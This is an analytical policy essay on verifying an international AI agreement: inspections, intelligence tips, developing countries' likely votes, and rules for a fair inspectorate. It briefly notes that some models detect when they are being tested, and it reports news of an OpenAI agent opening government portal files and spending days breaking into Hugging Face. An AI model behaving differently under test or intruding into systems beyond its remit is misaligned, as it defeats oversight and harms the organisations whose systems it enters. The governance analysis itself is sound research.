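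Almost three-quarters of these cases were American, probably because of how Beri and Baker chose them. Still, insiders may find it easier to come forward in an open society, and easier to expose a company than a military project. If so, whistleblowers might tell the body more about American companies than about Chinese ones, which would run against the usual pattern of selective supply. But Scher expects AI systems to do much of AI research themselves, and then fewer people would know enough to report a violation.

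### Testing a tip without uranium particles

In 2020 inspectors found processed uranium at Varamin, about 17 years after the IAEA thinks Iran stopped work there. A finished training run leaves no comparable trace on a chip, and it produces a file that someone can copy elsewhere and delete. Evidence may survive in logs, electricity records and people's memories, but inspectors need access to these.

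*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly contrasts nuclear verification, which depends on physical measurements that experts can check independently, with AI, which has no accepted way to show in advance whether a system will do harm. The contrast is weaker for data centres and chips, which inspectors can visit and count.

The nearest equivalent to a uranium particle might be a model that performs better than its declared training can explain. Scher suggests looking for these unexplained gains but accepts that they could only justify further investigation. Researchers cannot yet accurately predict a model's performance from the computing power and data used to train it, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Inspectors would also need access to the model, which a secret project would be unlikely to give them.

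It would be harder to clear an innocent state, too. The draft treaty would let officials search people and vehicles leaving the site during the 24 hours before a surprise inspection, which might stop someone from removing chips but not from deleting files. Inspectors who found nothing would then learn little about whether a violation had taken place, as at Lavisan-Shian after Iran demolished the buildings. The Belfer Center's argument that a falsely accused state should welcome inspectors would still hold for a warehouse with no chips, but it would be much weaker for a training run that supposedly ended months ago.

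Records made before any accusation could help both sides. At declared sites, the draft treaty provides for cameras, inspections with physical access to the chips, and reruns of declared work to see whether the results match. Scher also mentions a cryptographically signed record of a company's code, which would make later changes easier to detect. An honest operator with such records could answer a forged document much more convincingly than Iran could answer the laptop file.

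But these records would cover only chips the body already monitored, and many tips would be about other chips. Scher and Thiergart argue that most of the methods they examined need years of development, but that physical access can often make up for the missing technology. To request access to a secret site, the body would first need a tip good enough to locate it.

### What companies know

Private companies hold much of the evidence about AI. Governments may know nothing about an incident until a company tells them, and the company may not notice it right away.

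SBS News and The Straits Times reported that an OpenAI agent, an AI system that can carry out tasks on its own, opened files on an Australian government portal in June 2026, and that OpenAI learned of this in August, at least a month later. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, after at least ten more days.

An OpenAI agent spent days breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it.

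Neither incident broke an international agreement on AI, because none exists, but both are relevant to how an inspectorate should interpret a lack of tips. The American government may send no tip about an American company to protect the company, or because nobody has told it anything. An inspector investigating either incident would also need OpenAI's own records, so the suspect would hold much of the evidence. Khan's suppliers held evidence too, but they were spread over several countries, and inspectors could compare their papers.

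### Which charges would be stronger

The charge of leakage would be much stronger against a body like the one in the draft treaty than against the IAEA. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an ideal system as one that shows whether each side is obeying the rules while protecting both sides' most important secrets. The draft would instead require members to declare the location, type and number of their monitored chips, and the technical body would pass all this information to the United States and China.

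Members would also have to move these chips into a limited number of sites, partly because concentrated chips are easier to watch and disable, according to Scher and colleagues. As a last resort, a member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could attack it with cyber operations or military force, and the Council would review the attack afterwards. Scher and colleagues list the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran in June 2025 among their precedents. Iran fears that inspections will help its enemies choose targets, and one stated reason for the draft treaty's rules would be to make chips easier to attack.

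The charge that evidence is unproven or hidden would be stronger for training runs and research, where inspectors might have little except documents and testimony. A forged message about a secret training run could be very hard to disprove, and the accused would have only five days to explain. The charge would be no stronger for very large data centres, because inspectors could check claims about them by visiting.

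Unequal coverage would probably be a weaker charge against the draft AI treaty than against the NPT, at least on paper. The NPT lets five countries keep nuclear weapons that all its other members must renounce, while the AI treaty would set the same training limit for everyone, including the United States and China. A country also couldn't avoid the rules by refusing to join, as Israel has done with the NPT, because members would deny it AI chips and could still attack a dangerous project there.

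In practice the treatment would be less equal. Militaries and intelligence agencies could get lighter inspections of their data centres, which Scher and colleagues concede other countries might consider unfair. American and Chinese inspectors would also have to approve every member country's training runs above 10^22 FLOP, a hundredth of the limit.

The strength of the charge that states choose which tips to share would depend mainly on whether China sent tips too. If both China and the United States did, each would probably report violations that the other wanted to hide, and the charge would be weaker than it is against the IAEA. If nearly all the tips came from the United States, the charge would be stronger, because tips about American developers would be missing.

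## How developing countries would probably receive US-sourced AI tips

No government has said how it would respond if the United States reported a secret AI project to an international inspectorate, so any answer is a forecast. The best evidence is what developing countries said about AI in 2025 and 2026, and how they have treated American tips about nuclear work.

### What developing countries have asked for

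The Non-Aligned Movement has begun to apply language from the NPT to AI. Its *Statement by Delegation of the Republic of Uganda* (2025), which Uganda's deputy ambassador delivered to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October, says that measures on military AI must not undermine equitable access to the technology or the "inalienable right" of states to use AI for peaceful purposes. No treaty yet grants such a right for AI, but the NPT uses the same phrase about peaceful nuclear energy, and the Movement has long cited it against limits on enriching uranium.

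A week later the Movement's foreign ministers met in Kampala. Their *Kampala Declaration* (2025) never mentions AI, but some of it would apply to AI. The ministers wanted states to negotiate any binding rules on the security of information technology within the UN, by consensus. They condemned unilateral sanctions and asked governments to stop drawing up their own lists of offending countries. LatestLY reported that India's delegate complained at the meeting about technology divides.

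The Group of 77, which negotiates for developing countries on economic questions and often speaks jointly with China, set out a more detailed position in July 2026 at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Group of 77 (2026) called AI above all a development issue and asked for money, training, technology transfer and fair access to data and digital infrastructure. It described the UN as the most legitimate forum and insisted on national sovereignty and "policy space", meaning a government's freedom to choose its own policies. It also welcomed the first report of the UN's new scientific panel on AI, which it said confirmed that computing infrastructure, models and expertise are highly concentrated.

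Developing countries also widely agree that a few large economies should not decide how AI is governed by themselves. The South Centre, a think tank run by developing countries' governments, rejected leaving AI governance to "a handful of large economies alone" in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Civil society groups were harsher and said the emerging AI order lacked legitimacy, Lean (2026) reported in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*.

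In September 2026 the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo told the Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". According to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026), 128 delegations raised AI in that month's General Assembly debate, up from five four years earlier. Jahangir and Hendrix's *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (2026) reports that Pakistan supported calls to slow the most advanced AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Pakistan evidently fears that leading countries will use safety limits to keep others behind, and a US-sourced tip used to enforce such a limit would raise the same fear.

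Developing countries seem to have said little in public about the AI dialogue that the United States and China agreed to that month. This probably doesn't mean they approve, since they keep objecting in joint statements to decisions made by a few powers.

India has promoted a looser kind of cooperation. At its AI summit in February 2026, 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed a declaration that supported cheaper access to AI and "industry-led voluntary measures" for security (Business Today, *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration*, 2026). They also promised to respect national sovereignty (News, *5-day India AI Impact Summit 2026 ends with call to use AI*, 2026).

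The BRICS group, whose members include Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, wants AI governance under the UN, according to SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025). In a declaration a year later, its leaders called for safe AI, wider access to it and a "sovereign and self-reliant digital ecosystem", as Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026) reported.

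China has gone further and founded an institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set it up, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that President Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to "the call of the Global South".

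The only full list of signatories in circulation seems to be in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, from the technology and car site Supercar Blondie. It is probably right, because it matches AsiaOne's regional totals. On that list, 22 of the 29 founders belong to the NAM, including Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia, Pakistan and South Africa. Those 22 are less than a fifth of the Movement, and India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are missing, so China has support among developing countries but does not lead them as a bloc.

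### Inspections hardly come up

Very few of these statements concern verification. The Group of 77 did not mention AI inspections in Geneva. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists the aims of China's new organisation as cooperation, governance and making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", and does not mention checking what members do. The Non-Aligned Movement asked for a transparent and non-discriminatory framework for military AI, but did not say whether it should have inspectors. A government that calls for inclusion could either support or oppose inspections, so these governments should not be counted on either side.

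The Movement's views on other weapons are more informative. In the October 2025 statement, its members praised the Chemical Weapons Convention for having a verification system. They regretted that the treaty banning biological weapons has none and asked for new talks on a binding protocol with verification. They also urged the one state that refuses such talks to reconsider. They did not name it, but evidently meant the United States, which rejected a draft protocol in 2001.

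The Movement does not object to inspections as such, and on biological weapons it wants more of them than Washington does. It wants all states to negotiate the rules and be bound by them equally. In the same statement, it also complained that too few people from its member countries served in the UN's disarmament office.

### A forecast for three invented tips

Suppose an AI verification body has a 35-member board like the IAEA's, with 14 NAM members. Washington reports an undeclared data centre, and the board votes on whether to request an inspection. This scenario gives developing countries far more say than the draft treaty would.

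In the IAEA Board's votes on Iran, NAM members cast 21 of 27 votes in favour of two mild requests, but only 8 of 27 in favour of two findings of non-compliance. A request to look inside a building is closer to the mild requests, which suggests a starting estimate of about 11 votes out of 14. The numbers below adjust that estimate for each case. The adjustments are guesses, and any of them could easily be wrong by three or four votes.

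| Where the data centre is | NAM votes (for, against, abstaining) | Probable supporters | Probable abstainers | Evidence that might move abstainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Non-Aligned state | 8, 1, 5 | Morocco, Ecuador, the accused state's rivals | India, Indonesia, South Africa | Commercial satellite images, or a refusal to answer questions |
| China | 2, 3, 9 | The Philippines | India, Malaysia, the Gulf states | A matching inspection in the United States |
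| A partner of Washington, with an American operator | 10, 1, 3 | Pakistan, Malaysia, South Africa | Other hosts of American data centres | The host's consent, or the company's own records |

### A data centre in a Non-Aligned state

Suppose the tip consists of satellite images and shipping records suggesting that a Southeast Asian country has 10,000 undeclared advanced chips. The country replies that the building in the images is an ordinary commercial data centre and that somebody forgot to file the paperwork.

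That reply would be more believable than most of Iran's were. Enriched uranium has few innocent uses, but banks, hospitals and film studios all rent computing power. Many board members would also have their own data centres and wonder whose would be next. Support would therefore probably be somewhat lower than for the mild requests to Iran.

Morocco and Ecuador voted to find Iran in non-compliance in 2025, so they would probably vote in favour. India would probably abstain at first, because it favours voluntary measures and has a large computing industry to protect. Indonesia might do the same, unless the site was in a country it distrusted. Disclosure would probably persuade South Africa, which asked for it in Iran's case. Cuba would be the most likely to vote against. Brazil, which is not a NAM member, would probably look for a compromise and abstain if it found none. Nigeria is hard to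 predict, because it has joined the general demands for inclusion but stayed out of China's organisation.

Evidence that these governments could check without trusting Washington would persuade them most. Commercial satellites can photograph a data centre of this size, so Indonesia could buy its own images. Invoices from a reseller in a third country would also help. An intercepted phone call would persuade few governments that were not already convinced.

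The order of events would matter as much. If the inspectorate first asked the country for an explanation and got no answer, several abstainers would probably support an inspection. If the United States publicly demanded an inspection on the first day, the NAM would probably ask to see the evidence and ask that the accused state see it too, as it did for Iran and Syria.

### A data centre in China

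Few developing countries would want to vote on an inspection based on a US tip. China is the largest trading partner of many of them, and it negotiates alongside them at the UN. Some of the 22 NAM members in China's AI organisation would vote against an inspection, and most of the others would abstain.

India has a disputed border with China and did not join the organisation, but it would probably still abstain, because a rule that sent inspectors into one country on a rival's word would also let Pakistan send tips about India. The Philippines, which has a bitter maritime dispute with China and close military ties with Washington, would be more likely to vote in favour.

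Better evidence might do little to change how developing countries receive US tips. The best records of how many chips China has would often come from Taiwan, which manufactures most of the advanced ones. China claims Taiwan as its territory, and most developing countries do not recognise it as a state, so they could hardly cite its export records against Beijing. A Chinese engineer's testimony would be easier to use, but few engineers could safely give it.

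A US offer to be inspected too would probably win more votes than any photograph. The Movement usually complains of unequal treatment, and a pair of inspections would address that. If China then agreed, nearly every country could vote in favour without offending anyone.

The voting rule could decide whether an inspection in China went ahead. If the members outside the NAM voted as they did on the Iranian finding of June 2025, when 16 were in favour, the inspection would get 18 votes. This assumption favours the inspection, because many of those members also trade heavily with China. Eighteen votes would be enough if abstentions did not count, but not under the test-ban treaty's stricter rule, which would require 21. On the same assumption, an inspection in a Non-Aligned state would get 24 votes and pass under either rule, and developing countries would notice this difference in treatment.

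### An American company in a partner state

If Washington reported that one of its own companies was running an undeclared data centre in, say, a Gulf monarchy, developing countries would probably welcome the tip more than any other from the United States. They have complained for decades that supplying states protect their friends, and the tip would be evidence that those states sometimes don't.

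A US tip about an American company would also deserve more weight as evidence. Suppose American companies run 1,000 similar sites, 50 of which are violating the agreement. If Washington is so reluctant to embarrass these companies that it reports only 10 percent of the violators and 1 in 200 of the innocent sites, it sends 5 true tips and about 5 false ones. A site with a tip against it then has roughly an even chance of being in violation, compared with 6 percent when the tip came from the hostile government in the earlier example. The same reluctance leaves 45 of the 50 violators unreported.

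Suspicious governments would still ask about the motives behind a tip. A US administration might report a company because it had fallen out with the White House, or to help one American firm against another. These governments would also ask why the inspectors were going to the Gulf and not to the company's headquarters.

The host's attitude would probably matter most to the other members. If it invited the inspectors, the others would have little reason to oppose them. If it objected, other Gulf states might abstain out of solidarity. Countries hoping to attract American data centres might also abstain, because they would not want investors to associate them with surprise inspections. Pakistan, Malaysia and South Africa would have less to lose. If the host made the company hand over its electricity bills and computer logs, these could settle the matter fairly quickly.

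### Why the nuclear pattern might not repeat

Developing countries would less often be the accused. A limit on the very largest training runs would mainly bind American and Chinese developers, because few other countries have enough chips to break it. Most NAM members would be judging violations by others, and slowing the leaders might give these members time to catch up. But this depends on where the limits are set. Under the draft treaty's low threshold for declaring chips, many universities and small companies could also be the subject of a tip.

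Many governments also have reason to fear AI that other countries build. A hidden reactor mainly threatens its neighbours, but an AI system that attacks computer networks can do damage anywhere, and poorer countries have fewer people to repair the damage. A government might therefore want an inspection for its own protection. So far this seems a weaker motive than the wish for access. Pakistan supported pacing, but the Group of 77 spent much more of its Geneva statement on money, training and technology than on danger.

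American companies run or are building large data centres in several developing countries, including India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. These countries know how much electricity the sites use, so they can compare a tip with their own records. They might also support inspections if a good report made it easier to buy more chips. But a country that needs Washington's permission to import chips may vote with the United States out of dependence, as India may have done over Iran. Such votes would help an inspection go ahead without making anyone trust the tip.

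Lianhe Zaobao's *环球治理组织与美国讨论各国AI能力建设* reports that on 23 September 2026 the United States and a group of 30 small and medium-sized states agreed that every country has the right to develop AI according to its own circumstances. This also gives them some diplomatic common ground, but a country that did not want inspectors could cite the agreement against the United States.

The Movement's next chair, Uzbekistan, may also set a milder tone than Iran did in 2012. It takes over at a 2027 summit in Tashkent, and its president has proposed a forum where Asian experts would draft common recommendations on responsible AI, according to Trend's *Mirziyoyev proposes AI, climate resilience initiatives at CICA Summit*. Uzbekistan is also a founder of China's organisation, so its tone could be milder without being pro-American.

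### Why it could be worse

The US government already decides who may buy the best AI chips, and it would now also be reporting those who have too many. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped sales of advanced AI chips to most countries, including India, Brazil and the Gulf states. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before most of it took effect, but governments learned how easily the United States could ration the chips.

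Neither of the Movement's October 2025 texts mentions chip controls. The Movement complained about "undue restrictions" on nuclear technology exports and condemned unilateral measures only in general terms. But it could easily extend both objections to chips, and BRICS leaders already want to depend less on foreign suppliers.

A hidden data centre would often contain smuggled chips, so one tip could concern breaches of both the AI agreement and American export law, which other countries never agreed to. If inspectors confirmed the tip and Washington then punished the reseller, developing countries could reasonably say that an international body had been working for American customs. The next accused state would have a better excuse for refusing an inspection, and the eight votes forecast for inspecting a Non-Aligned state might fall to five or six.

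The nuclear treaty promised its members help with peaceful technology in return for inspections. WAM's *UN Secretary-General urges G77, China to advance financial, climate, technological justice* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres has urged support for a global fund to build AI capacity. But nobody has tied such a fund to inspections. At the same meeting, foreign ministers complained in the Group of 77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2026) that the world's technological system was still inequitable. Governments that want more computing power would have little reason to help police limits on it without getting something in return.

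An accused state could also seek a second opinion from another international body. Iran could criticise the IAEA in nuclear disputes, but it had no rival agency to consult. China's AI organisation has no announced role in verification, but its members could ask it to review an American tip. Many developing countries would then have two expert accounts and a political reason to avoid siding with either.

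The bombing of Iran would make governments more cautious about letting inspectors in. The NAM said in October 2025 that the attacks threatened the integrity of the whole IAEA safeguards system. A government that had to tell a body with American members where its main data centre was would surely think of Iran, especially if the agreement permitted attacks on dangerous projects.

President Trump has called AI risks a "hoax", according to The Straits Times. The United States would presumably have changed its position before joining a verification body. But if it did so shortly before reporting a competitor's data centre, many governments would suspect it was worried about the competition.

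## Rules that would answer the charges, and what they cost

Governments setting up an AI verification body could write rules to answer all four charges: selective supply, unequal coverage, hidden evidence and leakage. Existing inspectorates have tried most of these rules in some form. Nearly all of them have drawbacks, often that the inspectorate receives fewer tips.

| Charge | Rule | Closest precedent | Likely effect on tips |
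|---|---|---|---|
| Selective supply | Any member may submit tips | IAEA, OPCW | Little |
| | Some inspections drawn at random | OPCW, for chemical plants | Little, and it gives sources some cover |
| | Published counts of tips | Apparently none | Fewer, unless grouped and delayed |
| Unequal coverage | No start without the leading AI powers | Test-ban treaty | None |
| | One threshold for opening a case | Apparently none | Fewer about partners |
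| Hidden evidence | A summary and a right of reply | UN sanctions Ombudsperson | Fewer, unless suppliers can refuse |
| | No finding without the body's own evidence | IAEA in some cases, but not as a rule | Little |
| Leakage | Nothing flows back to suppliers | UNMOVIC | Fewer |
| | Permanent staff | UNMOVIC, partly OPCW | More |
| | Penalties for disclosure | IAEA | More |

### Selective supply

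Letting any member submit tips is the easiest of these rules to adopt, but it probably achieves the least. OPCW members can already demand inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, but the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that none has done so since the treaty took effect in 1997. Members have instead asked the OPCW for ad hoc missions in places such as Syria and Ukraine. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that an American-led coalition should have requested a challenge inspection instead of launching missiles at Syria.

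A right to submit tips does not give a small country satellites to gather evidence, and governments friendly to a violator could abuse the right. The draft AI treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. If an inspectorate copied that limit but dropped the American and Chinese vetoes, those governments could use up all 20 inspections on harmless sites. To prevent this, its staff would have to rank requests by the strength of the evidence.

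Random inspections do more to answer the charges, because no government chooses the target. The OPCW uses them for plants that make ordinary organic chemicals. A computer sorts each country's uninspected plants into three groups by a relevance score, based partly on output and type of product. According to the OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology for the Selection* (2011), 85 percent of first visits go to plants in the highest-scoring group, 10 percent to the middle group and 5 percent to the lowest. The treaty also provides for proposals from member states, but in 2011 the states still had not agreed on how to include those proposals.

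Even when plants are selected at random, governments can still argue about whether the formula is fair. Half of each plant's chance depends on geography. For this half, each country gets one point plus half the square root of its number of plants in the group. A country with 4 plants gets 2 points and one with 400 gets 11, so each plant in the smaller country is about 18 times as likely to be selected on this half of the formula. The aim is to spread inspections widely. OPCW (2023) reported that inspections in 2022 reached at least half the countries with eligible facilities, but not the preferred 60 percent. But a developing country with a handful of plants could reasonably say that the formula singles them out.

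The earlier example of 50 rivals and 50 partners shows how much random checks would help. Each group had 10 violators, and using tips alone, the body caught 54 percent of those among the supplier's rivals and 5 percent of those among its partners. Suppose the body also inspects 30 percent of all states at random, and an inspection has a 70 percent chance of detecting a violation. Random checks alone would then catch 0.3 × 0.7 = 21 percent of violators in each group.

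A violator escapes only if the tips and the random checks both miss it. If tips catch a share *t* of violators and random checks catch a share *c*, the body catches a share of *1 − (1 − t)(1 − c)*. For rivals, that share is 1 − 0.46 × 0.79, or 64 percent.

| States inspected at random | Violating rivals caught | Violating partners caught | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 5% | about 11 to 1 |
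| 4% | 55% | 8% | about 7 to 1 |
| 30% | 64% | 25% | about 2.5 to 1 |
| All | 86% | 72% | about 1.2 to 1 |

Inspecting 30 percent of states narrows the gap between rivals and partners only from 49 percentage points to 39, and most of the improvement in the ratio comes from catching more partners. Some bias would remain even if the body inspected every state, because inspectors would miss some violators, and tips would expose more of the missed violators among rivals than among partners.

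Thirty percent is also far more than the OPCW can inspect. *Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gulay and Forman, 2015) gives a budget of 169 inspections for 4,278 eligible plants that year, or about 4 percent. In the example, 30 random inspections would find only about three violators that the tips had missed.

Random checks need not discourage suppliers of intelligence. If a body made 30 random visits and 6 prompted by tips, the inspected state could not easily tell which kind a visit was, so the source would be safer. Random checks would also make up for some lost tips. With random checks at 30 percent, the body would still catch as many violators as before if the supplier sent nearly two-thirds fewer tips.

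The assumed detection rate is too high, because inspectors can choose sites only from a list and a secret data centre would not be on it. Sampling individual chips would partly solve this. The inspectorate could pick serial numbers at random from manufacturers' sales records and ask each country to produce those chips. If a country had diverted 5 percent of its chips to a secret site, a sample of 60 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. This method would still miss chips smuggled in before the records began. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips without waiting for new technology.

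Published counts would show how many tips each government had sent, which countries the tips concerned and how many the inspectors had confirmed. The body could then compare a lopsided count with the results of random checks. In the example, tips name 5.4 rivals and 0.5 partners, while random checks find 2.1 violators in each group. If that pattern lasted for ten rounds, the supplier could no longer plausibly say that its partners were better behaved. Selective supply is hard to prove now because nobody has such a comparison.

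A supplier could improve its count by sending trivial tips about friendly countries, so the table would have to separate serious violations from minor ones. Publication could also expose sources. If the table showed only one tip about a country that inspectors had visited in March, its government might work out who had talked. The body could reduce this risk by publishing three-year totals for groups of countries and leaving out tips from individuals.

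### Unequal coverage

To avoid another exemption like Israel's, the founders could have the agreement take effect only after the leading AI powers join. The NPT needed the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states, so it could take effect without Israel. The nuclear test-ban treaty set a much stricter condition, ratification by all 44 countries on a list, and is still not in force.

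Any country whose ratification is required can block the agreement, so the list of required countries should be short. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify is 81 percent for a list of two, 59 percent for a list of five, and about 1 percent for a list of 44.

The United States and China would have to be on it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. But the two powers could use their position to demand exemptions, such as for military data centres, and other members would then face the same unequal coverage inside the agreement.

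A common threshold for opening cases would address a different inequality, the kind that made the Board's treatment of South Korea and Egypt look suspicious. For example, staff might have to open a case whenever a country could not account for 1,000 advanced chips, regardless of its alliances. The body's board would decide how to respond to the case, but not whether to open it. A violator might try to stay just below the limit at each of several sites, so the body would have to apply the limit to the country's total.

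This rule could make selective supply worse. At present, a government that informs on a partner can hope to settle the matter quietly, but an automatic case would remove that option. If the supplier in the example responded by halving its already rare tips about partners, the share of violating partners caught would fall from 25 to 23 percent. The drop is small because random checks account for most of the 25 percent.

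### Hidden evidence

Giving the accused state a summary of the evidence and time to answer is fair, but intelligence services usually share reports on condition that the recipient passes nothing on without permission. Scher and colleagues call this the "third party rule". If the inspectorate insisted on showing every tip to the accused state, services that fear exposing their sources and methods would send fewer.

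The body could adopt a rule that it will use a tip in its case against the accused only if the supplier approves a summary. If the supplier refused, inspectors could use the tip only to decide where to look. Reviewers with security clearance would compare each summary with the original, so that a supplier could not leave out the parts that helped the accused.

A guilty state could use the right of reply to gain time. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state ten days to answer a formal request for clarification, but council discussions are not allowed to delay an inspection. The accused and the accuser can both take part when the council reviews the inspectors' report. An AI body could likewise inspect first and hold the hearing afterwards.

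The strongest protection against forged evidence is a rule that the body can find a violation only if it has gathered supporting evidence itself, such as chip counts, computer logs or interviews. In the earlier example of 120 tips, 25 of them true, this rule would lose 5 true findings and prevent about 93 false ones.

The board would miss many more violations if someone had already deleted the training run's files. If inspectors could confirm only 20 percent of such violations, the board would miss 20 of the 25. Some violators would escape even though the body had received a true tip about them.

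A guilty state might also refuse inspection, knowing that the body could then gather no evidence. But if refusal counted as proof of the violation, a hostile government could frame an innocent state by sending a false tip about a sensitive military site and waiting for the state to refuse. An AI body could instead treat the refusal as a breach in itself, as the IAEA's Board did with North Korea in 1993.

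### Leakage

UNMOVIC's one-way rule is the obvious model for keeping inspectors' findings from the states that supply intelligence. Rauf and Kelley, quoted by Jenkins, also thought the IAEA should not become a "feedback loop to intelligence agencies". The Chemical Weapons Convention is less strict, since the accusing state may send an observer if the inspected state agrees, and every member receives the inspectors' final report.

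Intelligence suppliers would probably share less if they got no information in return. They would also have more trouble learning which of their sources were wrong, and would keep sending bad tips from any bad informant they still trusted. At the end of a case, the inspectorate could tell all members whether it had confirmed the suspicion, without giving the supplier any private detail.

A complete ban is impossible because the governments that vote on a case need to know something about it, and the suppliers are usually among them. The body could tell its board how many chips are missing and how good the evidence is, but keep locations and technical details to itself.

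Permanent staff would have less reason than UNSCOM's borrowed experts to report to a government at home. But if nobody ever leaves, skills can go out of date, which would happen quickly in AI. The OPCW instead limits most inspectors to seven years, and it told members in 2025 that the limit made it hard to keep the necessary skills. Since November 2024 it has been allowed to rehire former inspectors, which it says has noticeably improved its work.

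Long contracts with the possibility of rehiring would suit an AI body too. Recruiting a politically balanced staff would be harder. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and the companies they name are American or Chinese. Unless the body trained people from other countries, its permanent staff would come mostly from the two powers that other members distrust.

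Penalties for disclosure should make suppliers more willing to share, as better secrecy did at the IAEA. But they would be hard to enforce, because a government that had received a leak from one of its own citizens would hardly prosecute that person. The draft AI treaty makes exposing a protected whistleblower a violation in its own right, but the United States and China could each block any punishment by the Council. Penalties can also deter honest staff from speaking up, even if they find a supplier's hidden antenna in the body's equipment. Staff would need a protected way to report this to the board.

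### If the complaint is about power

The main objection to all these rules is that fairer procedures will not satisfy a government, such as Iran's, whose real complaint is that other countries can threaten it. The Stimson Center's *Iran Begins Nuclear Standoff by Suspending Cooperation with IAEA* calls the agency's failure to condemn the 2025 attacks the "final straw" for Tehran. Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, lists the conditions Iran reportedly set for full cooperation: guarantees against further attack, continued uranium enrichment, and no return of UN sanctions. A summary of the evidence or a random draw would have met none of them. A country that cannot buy advanced chips because Washington refuses to sell them would probably feel much the same about an AI body.

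Abstainers usually outnumbered opponents in the votes on Iran, but they could not have defeated any of those resolutions by voting no. This record only partly supports the argument that the rules need to persuade undecided governments rather than satisfy the accused state, because abstainers, not opponents, decide most votes.

Abstentions would matter far more if a finding needed votes from a fixed share of all members. The test-ban treaty's rule would require 21 votes on the IAEA Board. Under that rule, five of the thirteen resolutions on Iran and Syria would have failed, including the Syrian finding and the 2025 finding against Iran. The four on Iran would have been only one or two votes short, with at least eleven governments abstaining, so the sponsors would have had a strong reason to offer those governments better evidence or a fairer hearing.

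It is less certain that procedures would change their votes. Disclosure might well have influenced South Africa, which asked for it in Iran's case. But the few governments that stopped abstaining on Iran between November 2025 and September 2026 did so without any change in procedure. Iran's continued refusal to admit inspectors seems a more likely reason. Fair rules would probably win over some abstainers, but not those that mainly fear a war or want to protect their trade.

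### Choosing a package

The most serious conflict is between two of the proposed rules. The agreement needs the United States and China, but they may refuse to join a body that keeps information from them. Scher and colleagues expect both to insist on checking compliance for themselves, so their draft gives both access to all the information. A possible compromise would let each see the inspection data about the other, while both receive only conclusions about other countries. This is unequal, but it keeps smaller countries' secrets from the two governments most able to exploit them.

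Sending the accused a summary before every visit based on a tip would also conflict with using random checks to hide the sources, because the accused could tell which visits were random. The summary should therefore come after the visit, and only if the staff propose a finding.

The most defensible set of rules would take effect once the United States and China had joined, and would apply the same threshold for opening every case. Any member could send tips, including secret ones, but inspectors could use the secret ones only as leads. A fixed share of inspections would be chosen at random, preferably from chip records. The accused would get a summary of the case and a hearing before any finding. A finding would have to rest on the body's own evidence and win the votes of three-fifths of the members. The staff would work only for the body, and suppliers would get no private reports.

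The three-fifths rule could let a real violator escape condemnation, as it would have let Iran in June 2025. That seems acceptable if inspectors can still visit without such a vote, because the investigation could continue and the board could vote again.

Washington might object most to the random inspections, since American companies own many of the sites and chips that a computer would select. If negotiators had to drop something, they could more safely give up the published counts, because without random inspections the body would again depend on governments to report their own partners.
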